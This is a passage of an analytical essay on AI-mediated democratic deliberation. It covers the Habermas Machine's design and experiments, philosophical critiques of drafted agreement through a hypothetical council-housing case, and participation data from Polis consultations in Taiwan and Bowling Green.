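Averaging scores assumes that a 6 from one person means the same as a 6 from another. Tessler and colleagues (2026) called this assumption questionable and pointed out that averaging may reward people who exaggerate how strongly they feel. The successor system uses rankings instead. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

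They modelled it on a caucus mediator, a person who meets each side privately before proposing terms that all of them might accept. The participants never speak to one another. A discussion of one question takes about 15 minutes and runs as follows:

1. Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion was 65 words long and usually included reasons.
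2. The drafting model takes in all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
3. A personalised reward model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, given what that person wrote.
4. The software treats these predictions as ballots and finds the winner by the Schulze method. It repeats the process from step 2 to obtain several winners.
5. The participants rate and rank those winners themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.
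6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the selected statement.
7. The drafting model writes new candidates using the opinions, the selected statement and the critiques. After another simulated election, the participants rank the revised statements.
8. The participants choose between the winning first statement and the winning revised one.

People therefore have the final say, but only on drafts that have already won a simulated election. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the machine infers people's preferences at this stage instead of asking for them. Asking would take too long, because the machine's statements averaged 126 words and reading 16 of them would take about eight minutes, over half the time available for the entire discussion.

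The training followed the 2022 recipe with some changes. The data came from 2,473 participants in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions. The researchers again fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on statements with high quality ratings, but for the reward model they used a much smaller version with 1.4 billion parameters. They broke each participant's ranking into pairs of statements and trained the reward model to predict which of the two the person preferred. They used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into the probability that one option beats another:

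$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

The scores $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the reward model's outputs for statements $i$ and $j$, given one participant's opinion. The predicted probability that the participant prefers $i$ is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if $r_i$ is one point higher. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the choices people made. To predict a participant's whole ranking, the software sorts the statements by their scores for that participant, so it never has to compare scores between people.

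### What the voting rule decides

The Schulze method compares candidates two at a time, and a candidate that beats every other one wins. Sometimes no candidate does, because the results go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The method then measures the strength of each chain of victories by the weakest victory in it.

Suppose five people are discussing the voting age. Statement A is that the government should lower it to 16 for all elections. Statement B is that the government should start with local elections, and C is a clumsier version of B. Three people rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A.

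A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so A wins under the Schulze method. B wins if the same ballots are counted by the Borda method, which gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. A gets 6 points from three first places, B gets 7 from two first places and three second places, and C gets 2.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulze (head-to-head wins) | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
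| Borda (points) | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |

The two rules reflect different ideas of fairness. Schulze ranks A above B because three people prefer it, while Borda ranks B above A because everybody puts B first or second and two people put A last. People who disagree about majority rule could reasonably disagree about which method to use, but the researchers had already chosen one for them.

They had a good technical reason to choose the Schulze method, because near-copies of a statement do not affect whether it beats its rivals. This property matters when a machine writes 16 versions of much the same text. The Borda method lacks it. If we remove C from the example, A wins the Borda count by 3 points to 2, so B won only because of C, an inferior copy that nobody put first. A drafting model could accidentally tip a Borda election by writing one position several times.

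Tessler and colleagues argue in 2026 that an explicit rule is itself an advantage, because people can see how the system weighs their views and could change the rule to give minorities more influence. Someone who just asks a chatbot to summarise a discussion has no such control. The transparency is limited, though, because the rule is applied to a model's guesses about what people would want.

### Against human mediators

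The 2024 study had 5,734 participants, all in the UK, and collected its training and evaluation data between January and August 2023. It tested a fine-tuned version of a 2022 model, and later models may do better.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 participants in 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as its mediator. They trained these mediators to write group statements and offered them a bonus of up to about half their base pay if the group preferred their statements. The other members saw one statement from the human mediator and one from the machine for each question.

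Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, and they rated its statements higher for quality and endorsed them more strongly. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer on average, and people tend to favour longer texts, but the difference in endorsement remained after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. The panel's ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

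A lead of 56 to 44 over amateurs is modest. The human mediators had no critique round, and a professional who could question the parties might have done better. But the researchers say the machine's main promise is speed, fairness and scale, not superhuman mediation. It produced statements within seconds, while people needed several minutes. For a whole society, matching a trained amateur would be useful, because a million participants would form 200,000 groups of five for each question, each needing a mediator.

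In a larger set of experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one about two thirds of the time. They may have preferred it because they had put effort into it. To test this, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques, then showed them statements from two versions of the machine, one that had received the critiques and one that had not. The groups ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

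The researchers also ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see which mattered most. According to the 2026 paper, the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. The system's advantage therefore came more from predicting which of many drafts the group would accept than from writing a good draft. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and more modern model, was worse at predicting people's rankings than the researchers' small reward model when given instructions but no fine-tuning. That test was in 2024, so it is weak evidence of how well current models would do, but it suggests that developers should test this skill separately and not infer it from fluent prose.

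### Whether groups became less divided

Before and after the session, participants also said how much they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers measured division by the gap between the percentages of a group on each side. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points, a four-to-one split scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100.

The score rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so this is equivalent to one person switching in one discussion out of five. In the first of three cohorts, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. These are sizeable changes for a session of about an hour, although participants reported no change in their view in 60% of discussions and said it had moved closer to the group's in 30%.

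In a further experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their groups remained as divided as before. This suggests that a draft of shared ground can reduce division in a way that exchanging opinions does not. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the benefit may come from the procedure rather than from AI itself. If so, the main argument for software is that it can run the procedure cheaply.

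The researchers took the second measurement straight after the session, which leaves open whether people kept their new views.

### What happened to minorities

In the five-person election, A would win even though two people ranked it last. The critique round gives those two people a second chance to influence the text.

To find out whether minorities took this chance, the researchers used a program that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. They treated these numbers as coordinates and, for each question, drew a line from a plain "no" to a plain "yes". The positions of the opinions and group statements along this line let them estimate how far each statement leaned towards the minority.

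On average, minorities made up 29% of a group and had a weight of 29% in the first statement, which rose to 36% after the critiques. Almost all the statements (96%) lay between the most opposed opinions in the group. The measure is rough, since a text's position on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in how people rated their own stance. A statement could also move towards the minority by acknowledging its worries while still recommending what the majority wants. Even so, the pattern fits the supporters' claim that dissenters can change the text by criticising it.

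Although the minority view gained weight in the shared statements, people's own views shifted more often toward the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of the discussions that began with disagreement, and the minority grew in 20 to 26%. The researchers found no sign that this happened because participants had seen too many statements that favoured the majority.

### A sample that resembled the country

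Most participants came from a crowdsourcing platform. To test the machine on a more typical public, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation that recruits people for citizens' assemblies. It selected 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. In April and May 2023 they met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions in small groups.

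Endorsement of the statements was about as high as before, and the groups again became less divided. Because every group discussed the same questions, it was also possible to check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. The researchers found some evidence of this on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence was weaker for the other three (national pride, the minimum wage and net zero emissions). Views on Brexit did not change.

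Supporters see this as a small-scale example of what society-in-the-loop needs, with a cross-section of the public considering a value conflict and reaching a new position. The asylum result is also a reason for caution. Support crossed the halfway mark although participants had heard no experts and had never spoken to one another, so the group statements were a large part of the information they had. The researchers found no evidence that bias in the statements caused the shifts, but anyone who wanted to sway public opinion would clearly value the power to shape those statements.

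### Newer mediators and reluctant participants

Since 2024, researchers have tried related systems on other tasks. Tessler and colleagues cite early evidence that one of them, Supernotes, can improve Community Notes, the crowd-sourced fact-checks on the social network X. This brings AI drafting closer to everyday use, although corrections to posts usually concern facts more than values.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, make the economic case. A citizens' assembly typically has 50 to 200 members, partly because each additional member adds to the cost of facilitators, venues and pay. With a language model, the added cost of each participant is mostly for computing power, and the price of a given quality of output has fallen roughly tenfold a year. They also warn that summaries by language models often under-represent minority views. The Habermas Machine did better in the 2024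 tests, perhaps because, unlike an ordinary summary, it let dissenters vote and object.

*Habermolt* (2026) says AI mediators can combine hundreds or thousands of opinions, but argues that participants' attention is now the limit, because people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. Enríquez and colleagues would object that people have to take part themselves to gain the benefits of deliberation, such as changing their minds and having to justify their views to others. If a representative concedes a point on someone's behalf, that person may never learn why the other side cared about it.

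Many people may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. They were not asked to judge any AI output. The British participants in 2024 knew that an algorithm had written the statements and endorsed them anyway, but they had already signed up for a paid experiment. Together, the findings suggest that recruiting people could be harder than winning over those who take part.

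### Easing the trilemma

Tessler and colleagues (2026) consider whether AI mediation can ease Fishkin's trilemma between participation, deliberation and equality. They find the idea promising but say it still needs a lot of research.

The case for these models is strongest on equality. Everyone writes in private, so a confident speaker cannot dominate the discussion, and every simulated ballot counts the same. But participants are treated equally only if the reward model predicts everyone's preferences equally well. Someone who writes in non-standard English or struggles to explain a position could get an inaccurate ballot without knowing it. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them. They also acknowledge that the 2024 system did nothing to make its candidate statements diverse beyond preventing exact duplicates. If none of the 16 drafts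 includes a person's position, a fair election among them does little to help that person.

Language models could save participants a lot of time. If a million people each spent 15 minutes on a question, they would need 250,000 hours in total, compared with 6.9 billion hours if each of them read a paragraph from everyone else. Tessler and colleagues point out that the amount of text the leading models can take in at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. They also propose merging the statements of small groups in stages. But the 2024 experiments did not test groups of more than five people, and the researchers warn that optimising for endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements.

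The machine contributes least to deliberation in Fishkin's sense, which requires people to think an issue through. It cannot check facts, so it may turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement. Tessler and colleagues suggest adding an AI expert that participants can question, or a coach that helps them clarify their views before the group begins. They recognise that either could also steer people towards a conclusion. In the 2024 design, participants learned other people's reasons only through the drafts, and they had no chance to build trust and empathy by meeting one another.

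The researchers use "common ground" to mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of a discussion, without necessarily personally believing them. A group statement might even record agreement on one point and disagreement on another, which would give later negotiators an agenda. This partly answers the critics described in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), who think that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself.

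Tessler and colleagues treat the machine's statements as proposals for people to criticise, revise, approve or reject, and do not claim that the machine should make decisions. They mention negotiations between political parties or states as a more speculative use, and suggest that AI might handle only the first phase and leave the details of high-stakes agreements to existing practices. On this account, negotiating values in the full sense, including who bears the burdens, would still mostly be up to people.

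They also don't show whether participants would be honest if the outcome mattered. The system relies on people writing what they think, but someone who understood it might overstate a position to move the draft closer to what they want. Participants in the 2023 assembly had little reason to try this, because they could compromise on the retirement age and still retire when they had planned to.

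## The case that drafted agreement is not negotiation

Suppose the participants do have something to lose. A town council plans to let software decide who gets each vacant council flat, and it asks residents how the software should rank applicants. Of the town's 40,000 residents, 500 take part, using the Habermas Machine in groups of five. Ruth has been on the waiting list for nine years. Her group's first statement puts applicants with the most urgent medical needs first, however long others have waited. Ruth writes in her private critique that people on the list chose jobs and schools because they expected their turn to come, and that the council would be breaking its word. The machine's revised statement adds that nobody already on the list will lose their place to a new applicant.

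Four of the five members prefer the new version. The fifth, Daniel, has a seriously ill daughter and was about to apply for a flat. His family will now wait behind people whose needs are less urgent. Ruth's objection led to the new wording, yet neither Daniel nor any other resident has read anything she wrote.

Supporters can call this a success because one person with a good objection moved a group that had overlooked her. Critics reply that Ruth and Daniel have not negotiated anything, and some doubt that they have even deliberated.

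### Ruth and Daniel never answer each other

Habermas, the machine's namesake, distinguishes two ways of getting others to go along with something. In strategic action, a person uses whatever works, such as threats, rewards or flattery. In communicative action, people try to reach an understanding, and each accepts the result only because the reasons for it seem good. Anyone who speaks this way implicitly claims that what she says is true and right by standards the others could share, and that she means it. Her listeners can challenge any of these claims, and she then owes them a reason.

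Ruth makes all three claims in her objection. In a meeting, Daniel could ask whether the council ever promised anyone a flat, whether a broken promise matters more than a sick child, and whether Ruth would care about the promise if she were at the bottom of the list. She could question him in turn, and either might change their mind.

The critics' argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

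1. An agreement has authority over people because they reached it by exchanging reasons and answering one another.
2. In the Habermas Machine, participants do not exchange reasons or answer one another.
3. A group statement therefore lacks that authority, however many members endorse it.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, defends the second premise in detail. By his count, participants act only four times, writing twice and evaluating twice, always alone. The machine does the rest by predicting what they will accept. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, agrees in *Computation and Deliberation*, an article in Communications of the ACM. He imagines people in separate pods making policy by interacting only with the machine, and thinks it would be misguided to call this deliberation.

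*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots are not communicative agents in Habermas's sense. They adapt to what users write, but they do not reflect on their own norms and change course as a result. If that is right, the machine does not itself listen to Ruth or test what she claims.

The way the system works supports the critics here. No part of it checks whether the council made a promise. Ruth's clause got through because the reward model predicted that the group would rank it highly. A false objection could have worked just as well if it led to a clause that the group liked. Still, the text reflects more than predicted approval, because the members themselves voted at the end, and Daniel voted against the clause.

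Critics also dispute the name "Habermas Machine". The designers chose it because they thought Habermas predicted agreement. Palomo Hernández replies that, for Habermas, discussion requires people to be open to agreement, and that he even called consensus "unattainable" in a 2022 article. If so, the designers misread Habermas, but that does not make their procedure worse.

The first premise is too strong. Governments that refuse to sit in the same room sometimes negotiate through a go-between, and nobody thinks the resulting treaty lacks authority because the delegates never met. Keeping people apart can also help. Tessler and colleagues point out that participants who do not face one another feel less pressure to say what is socially acceptable, and that the mediator need not reveal who holds which view. Daniel, for example, may not want to discuss his daughter's illness in front of the neighbours.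 Participants surveyed after the 2024 experiments felt most of the time that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, but none of them stood to lose a home.

But a go-between also carries replies. A delegate who hears that the other side wants a certain clause can ask what they would give in return and send back a counter-offer. In the 2024 design, members all submit their critiques at the same time, and after the revision they can only rate, rank and choose. So Daniel first sees Ruth's clause when it is too late to comment on it. He can vote against it, but he cannot tell anyone what he would lose under it or propose an exception for sick children.

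The designers could largely repair this design fault. Tessler and colleagues note that the process could continue for more rounds. Designers could also show members which clause responds to an objection and what the objection was. With both changes, the procedure would look a lot like negotiation through a go-between, whereas now it is closer to a vote on whether to ratify a text somebody else wrote.

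The DeepMind team found that the machine's drafts reduced division, while only reading one another's opinions did not. This gives the critics some further support, since it fits Palomo Hernández's claim that the machine's proposals, rather than persuasion by peers, change participants' positions. But the finding does not show that a real exchange would have failed, because the people who read one another's opinions could not reply to them either.

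### Whether disagreement is a fault to repair

Ruth and Daniel are in conflict because the town has too few flats. The council asked how to share them out, and the machine produced a sentence that four out of five people could accept. Nobody asked why the town has so few flats or who decided not to build more.

Palomo Hernández thinks tools like this take the politics out of political conflict. He says the designers assume that agreement is possible and desirable, and judge the machine by how much agreement it produces. By that measure, a group that discovers its positions are irreconcilable has failed, even though it may have learned something true and important. He draws two requirements from Habermas's work. Reflexivity means people can challenge anything, including the question and the procedure, and fallibility means every outcome stays open to challenge. He argues that the machine violates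 both, because designers and software settle the question in advance and then present the final statement as the result of a completed process.

Palomo Hernández takes his evidence on the questions from the experiments. The researchers gave their language model example questions to imitate, including whether horoscopes are good for people to read, and he asks why the regulation of large technology companies was not among them. He also objects that the researchers never specified what made a question offensive enough to remove, and that a model working from past controversies cannot identify a settled consensus that people may want to reopen.

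Palomo Hernández points out that the process also has no place for intermediaries between individuals and the state, the organisations through which people usually pursue such disputes. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes a related critique by Oleart and Palomo Hernández, that technological fixes reinforce depoliticisation and "disintermediation", the loss of these intermediaries. In a tenants' association, Ruth and Daniel might have discovered that they both want the council to build more flats and campaigned for that together, but the machine gives each of them a private text box. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* suggests that this design appeals to engineers because they tend to favour methods that efficiently aggregate beliefs people already hold.

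Several of these criticisms apply to the experiment more than to the method. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that generating questions is not strictly part of the machine, and that participants could choose their own. Researchers who pay volunteers to discuss politics also have good reasons to screen the questions. Palomo Hernández's complaint that the machine applies a utilitarian idea of fairness fits the average scores of the 2022 version better than the rankings of the 2024 one. Human organisers have similar powers. At the European Union's citizens' panels, their staff pool the separate groups' proposals and assemble the final list for the vote. He accepts that many of his criticisms also apply to other organised forms of deliberation, but he thinks AI makes the problems worse.

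Tessler and colleagues also say AI should not collapse people's opinions into a forced perspective. Their idea of common ground allows disagreement to be recorded, and participants can reject what the machine proposes.

That last reply depends on the ballot. In the 2024 procedure, members could give both final statements a low rating, but one of them still won. A right to reject a draft means little unless "neither" is an option and the convener has said in advance what will happen if it wins. If the council promised to publish "no agreement, because residents will not accept this shortage" when "neither" won, Ruth and Daniel's group could send the dispute back to the councillors, who control the building budget.

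So the objection is strong against any consultation that has to end in a shared statement, but weaker against one that may end without one. The council still has to give the next vacant flat to someone, whatever the town later decides about building more. People often negotiate a small question while they still disagree about a larger one. A trade union that settles this year's pay, for example, does not accept how the company is run. Residents can help write the ranking rule without giving up the larger argument, as long as the council does not treat their statement as consent to the shortage.

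### The residents who were not there

Most of the 40,000 residents learn about Ruth's clause only when the council publishes the new rule. One of them, a woman with a heart condition, finds that she will have to wait for years. She may ask why she should accept a rule just because a few hundred strangers arrived at it with a computer program.

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, has made the best-known argument on this side of the debate. In her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, she opposes reforms that try to improve decisions by sparing most citizens the work of taking part. Habermas (2020), in his *Commentary on, Cristina Lafont, Democracy Without Shortcuts*, called the book a "powerful reconstruction" of the participatory view of democracy. Her central idea is blind deference, which she treats in *Defending Democratic Participation Against Shortcuts* (2020) as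 the opposite of self-government, because people who must defer blindly to others do not meet even a minimal condition for governing themselves.

In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) distinguishes political, reflective and informational senses of the term. Taken at face value, the labels correspond to three things the woman with the heart condition lacks: control over the people who took part, a chance to weigh their reasons, and knowledge of what those reasons were.

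Even if Daniel resembles the woman in age, income and health, he is not entitled to make concessions for her, and he voted against the clause anyway. Nor were the other participants entitled to do so, even if the 500 of them were a fair sample of the town. Lafont compares the belief that such a sample can speak for the whole town to populism. A populist leader claims to embody the people, and admirers of randomly selected panels often call the members "citizen-representatives". In both cases, somebody claims to speak for others without their permission.

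Successful deliberation makes the problem worse, because the more participants change their minds, the less their final views match those of the people they were chosen to resemble. In the virtual assembly of 2023, for example, a representative sample of the public became more favourable to letting asylum seekers in. Supporters can say that this shows what the country would think if everyone went through the same process, but someone outside the assembly who still holds the earlier majority view has to trust that the process would have changed her mind for good reasons.

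A natural reply is that everyone defers to other people all the time. Nobody can study every law, and if self-government required all citizens to endorse every policy, no large society would have governed itself. Deference need not be blind if people use their own judgement about whom to trust, on what, and how far, as a patient does when she checks a surgeon's record before following the surgeon's advice.

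That seems right, but it requires something to check. A citizens' assembly can publish its evidence and broadcast its debates, so outsiders can judge the arguments for themselves. The Habermas Machine leaves no debate to follow, only private opinions, critiques and drafts. The council could publish those, but Ruth may have written candidly because she expected her neighbours not to read it. The privacy that protects participants from social pressure therefore also keeps everyone else from seeing the record they would need to trust the result. The council could partly solve this by publishing each clause with an anonymous version of the objection behind it. The woman with the heart condition could then at least learn that the clause rests on a supposed promise, and ask the council whether it ever made one.

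Tessler and colleagues also reply that decisions affect far more people than take part in deliberating on them, and that digital tools might narrow this gap. This would help, but it would not answer Lafont completely. Even if all 40,000 residents took part in groups of five, only five of them would have voted on Ruth's clause before it went any further. Everyone in the other 7,999 groups would be in nearly the same position as the woman with the heart condition.

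How much this matters depends on what the council does with the statement. In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, a summary of the debate about Lafont's book, Vrydagh (2020) notes that most randomly selected panels only advise. Politicians can therefore pick the recommendations they like, so some reformers want to give the panels more power. Lafont's objection becomes more serious as the panels gain power. If the council makes the clause binding because 500 people endorsed it, the objection succeeds. But if councillors debate the clause in public, vote on it and answer for it at the next election, the machine has supplied only a proposal. Any authority the proposal has then comes from the usual politics, in which residents defer to people they can remove.

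### A claim to be heard by a person

Ruth got what she asked for, but she might still feel that nobody listened to her. That may be a real complaint, because a system can respond to someone without listening, as a lift does when somebody presses the button.

In *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, Pressly asks what people may lose and gain when machines become partners in democratic deliberation. He observes that researchers have written a lot about AI's effects on policymaking and representation, but relatively little about its effects on the experience of being a citizen. A demanding answer to his question is that people owe one another a human listener.

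The argument for such a duty can start from what Ruth wrote. She wrote that her neighbours were about to wrong her, which is more than a preference for keeping her place. That complaint calls for a response from the people it accuses, who might apologise, deny it or explain why they have to go ahead anyway. The machine can remove the cause of the complaint, but it cannot admit a wrong on the neighbours' behalf, and they don't even know that anyone has accused them of one.

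Daniel loses something too. He knows only that a clause appeared and that his family will wait longer because of it. If he had heard Ruth describe her nine years on the list, he might have resented the clause less, or at least known that the person he lost to had a reason. Sætra argues that the most meaningful democratic work happens through friction between people, because anger and disagreement help them see what others value. He also notes that the 2024 study did not measure whether participants came to respect or understand one another. Tessler and colleagues concede that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if they do not trust each other, and say that nobody yet knows how much such trust matters for large-scale deliberation.

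Supporters can fairly reply that existing processes rarely provide this attentive human listener either. Nobody hears a voter's reasons in a polling booth, and a resident who writes to a council may get a standard letter back. Public meetings are little better for someone like Ruth. Enríquez and colleagues point out that these meetings favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and tend to shut out shift workers. Without the machine, Ruth would probably have been asleep or at work while her more confident neighbours settled the matter.

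This reply is a convincing defence of using the machine, but it does not make the result a negotiation. An election gets its authority from counting everybody equally. Nobody presents it as an exchange of reasons, and the losers know that they lost a count. But a group statement that begins "we believe" suggests that the members worked something out together. If they didn't, the council should present it as a text that most of them approved.

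AI could also help people listen to one another instead of writing their conclusions for them. Tessler and colleagues cite a study of a Stanford online platform where software moderates video discussions. Participants rated these discussions about as highly as ones with human moderators, including on whether they had considered opposing arguments. Enríquez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a language model suggested more considerate wording to people arguing across party lines. The suggestions improved the conversations without shifting participants' views on policy. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that finds agreement among positions people have written themselves from AI that writes the agreed text, and they worry that the second kind may replace deliberation. By that standard, Polis is safer than the Habermas Machine, although neither lets participants reply to one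 another.

A human facilitator could also edit the machine's drafts, as Tessler and colleagues suggest. The facilitator would read Ruth's objection, notice that her clause hurts Daniel, and go back to both before anyone voted. This seems best for a single group, but 8,000 groups would need many facilitators.

No mass democracy has ever provided a human listener for every objection, so it is hard to prove that citizens have a right to one. But the right would be easier to honour than it sounds, because it does not require everyone to read everything. Suppose all 40,000 residents wrote an objection of 65 words, the average length of an opinion in the 2024 experiments. At 240 words a minute, one council officer could read them all in about four and a half working weeks. For a million people, it would take about 113 officers one week. Answering the objections would take far longer, but the residents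 could share that work, since each would need only about 16 seconds to read one other person's objection. The council could send Ruth's objection to Daniel without her name and give him five minutes to reply before the machine wrote another draft.

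## Whether the methods work with thousands of people

A council with enough officers could read a million objections, but no single resident could. Whether a consultation of that size works depends on how much software can process, how much time people will give, and whether anyone can check the result. Software has done much more to increase how much can be processed than to increase the time people give or make the result easier to check.

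### Most of the votes are missing

Polis processed the votes in the Uber consultation without difficulty, but participants cast only 14% of the votes they could have. The 1,737 participants cast 47,539 votes on 196 statements, out of a possible 340,452. Even if every vote had gone to the 98 statements that survived moderation, 72% of the possible votes on them would have been missing.

This matters little for judging a single statement, because each one received about 243 votes on average, as many as a small opinion poll. It matters more when Polis compares participants to form opinion groups. Participants cast about 27 votes each. If those votes were spread evenly over the statements, two participants picked at random would have voted on only about four of the same ones.

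Polis fills in missing votes with averages. If 60 people support a statement and 40 oppose it, Polis records +0.2 for everyone who never saw it, as if they all mildly agreed. This is reasonable if the people who voted resemble those who did not. But Tang recalls that the practical proposals about Uber came in the fourth week, so anyone who voted in the first week and never returned was given averages on the statements that shaped the agenda. The consensus score counts only real votes, but it depends on how people are grouped, and the averages help determine the groups.

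Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, calls this method arguably crude and questions it on democratic grounds, because it attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. He writes that software for large deliberations must choose which statements to show each person, since nobody will answer them all, and estimate the missing answers from the votes it has. It must then reduce the results to a map, sort people into groups and pick a few statements that fairly represent everyone.

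Polis uses standard techniques to draw the map and form the groups, and Grossi doubts that these techniques suit a democratic purpose. K-means, which forms the groups, minimises the total squared distance between participants and the centres of their groups. That total can be low even if a few people are far from their group's centre, so the map shows them as members of a group whose views they hardly share. Computer scientists have developed fairer ways of grouping people, but someone must first decide what "fair" means, and Grossi leaves that open. He finds it striking how little researchers have written about which algorithms should run these platforms, given how much they have written about the platforms' promise.

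### Four minutes each

Better algorithms would still have to work with the votes people are willing to cast. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations. The median participant cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes. Only 8.5% of participants are known to have returned for another session, but Polis recognises people by a cookie, so it would count someone who returned on another device as new.

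At least a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session, which is normally too few for Polis to place them in a group. In the Uber consultation, the seven-vote minimum excluded 499 people, or 29% of participants. The turnout a convener announces can therefore be much larger than the number of people Polis places in groups.

Gelauff also found that people vote slightly more when there are fewer statements to vote on. In 48 of the conversations, participants could get through most of the statements, and the median participant answered 93% of those available. In 64 open-ended conversations, where new statements kept arriving, the median participant answered 15%. People spent just under four minutes in both kinds, but cast a median of 33 votes when they could finish the list and 27 when they could not. Gelauff suspects that people like to complete a list when they can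 see the end, but he cannot show that this is the cause because conversations were not randomly assigned to the two kinds.

A convener can therefore get a nearly full table of votes by keeping the list short. But participants then have less influence over what is on the list, which matters if they are supposed to look for options that nobody had thought of at the start.

### Bowling Green

The largest conversation in Gelauff's collection drew 33,547 people and more than two million votes. Aufstehen, a left-wing German movement, held it in 2018 to ask its early supporters what the movement should stand for. Because these participants already supported the movement, a smaller consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, is a better test of how a general public takes part.

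Bowling Green lies in Warren County, which expects its population to grow from about 150,000 to 233,000 by 2050. From 14 February to 17 March 2025, residents used Polis to suggest ideas for the area's future and vote on one another's suggestions. Volunteers already working on a plan for the county supplied the first statements. Innovation Engine, a local firm, ran the project with Polis's makers and Google's Jigsaw unit, and published the totals in *We Asked. You answered*. Residents submitted 3,940 ideas, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents ideas*.

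| | Uber, 2015 | Bowling Green, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,737 | 7,890 |
| Statements | 196 | 3,940 |
| Votes cast | 47,539 | 1,034,868 |
| Share of possible votes | 14% | 3.3% |
| Votes per participant | 27 | 131 |
| Votes per statement | 243 | 263 |

Each resident cast nearly five times as many votes as each participant in Taiwan, but there were twenty times as many statements, so the table of votes was much emptier. Two residents picked at random would again have voted on only about four of the same statements. At the pace Gelauff measured, voting on every statement would have taken more than nine hours. A small number of very active voters may also have raised the average to 131 votes, since only about one in ten participants in Gelauff's conversations cast that many in a first session.

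PBS reported that about 10% of Bowling Green's residents took part. But the question was about the whole county, and the 7,890 participants were only about 5% of its population. That is still a high turnout for local government. Doug Gorman, who heads the county's administration, told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting attracts 23 people, 20 of whom "aren't happy". He called the consultation, in which participants didn't meet, the largest town hall in America.

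The participants chose to take part, and the site stored no demographic data, so its records cannot show how closely they resembled their neighbours. The National Civic League's *2026 All-America City Finalist* page credits the process with reaching students, first-time participants and people of all backgrounds, which may be true but is something the voting data cannot confirm.

High turnout does not correct the bias from self-selection. Suppose 30% of residents want a bigger airport and are three times as likely to take part as everyone else. They will make up about 56% of participants, whether 800 people take part or 80,000. More votes reduce random error but not this bias, and they can make the biased result look more convincing.

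Self-selection could bias an AI-mediated consultation about AI. The German study that *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* cites found that people sceptical of AI were especially unwilling to join deliberations that AI facilitated. If a society used AI to negotiate the values that govern AI, sceptics might therefore be underrepresented.

Jigsaw's next project, We the People, asked around 2,500 Americans about the country's future. In PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide*, the pollster Scott Rasmussen says that the organisers chose participants at random and matched the sample to the nation on characteristics such as age, race, party and education. This should produce a more representative group than an open website would, but it means that not everyone can take part.

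AI played a limited role in Bowling Green. After the voting closed, Jigsaw's Sensemaker tool, which runs on Google's Gemini model, sorted the ideas into topics, measured agreement on them and wrote summaries. In the Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050*, Darshana Narayanan of the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, described reading thousands of lines of text as a bottleneck for human facilitators. In *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*, Jigsaw promises insights "in minutes rather than months", while Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* puts the saving at 28 days of work. Both claims come from the company that supplied the tool. A note on the published report advises readers to check its conclusions before basing decisions on them, and checking would use up some of the time saved.

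Eight groups of volunteers then combined the public's ideas with their own. Innovation Engine condensed their recommendations into nine priorities. The volunteers' BG 2050 Initiative presented these to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026 in its *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). One priority includes redeveloping the riverfront, an idea that had drawn over 80% positive feedback, according to Gorman's *What Could BG Be?* in the Bowling Green Daily News.

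Bowling Green's residents had no budget to divide, so they could support more parks, more schools and better public transport without saying which should wait. Nearly 8,000 people supplied wishes and reactions, and around 100 volunteers did most of the work of turning them into priorities. The project is good evidence that software can collect and sort the views of thousands of people, but those people did not have to negotiate.

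### What anyone can check

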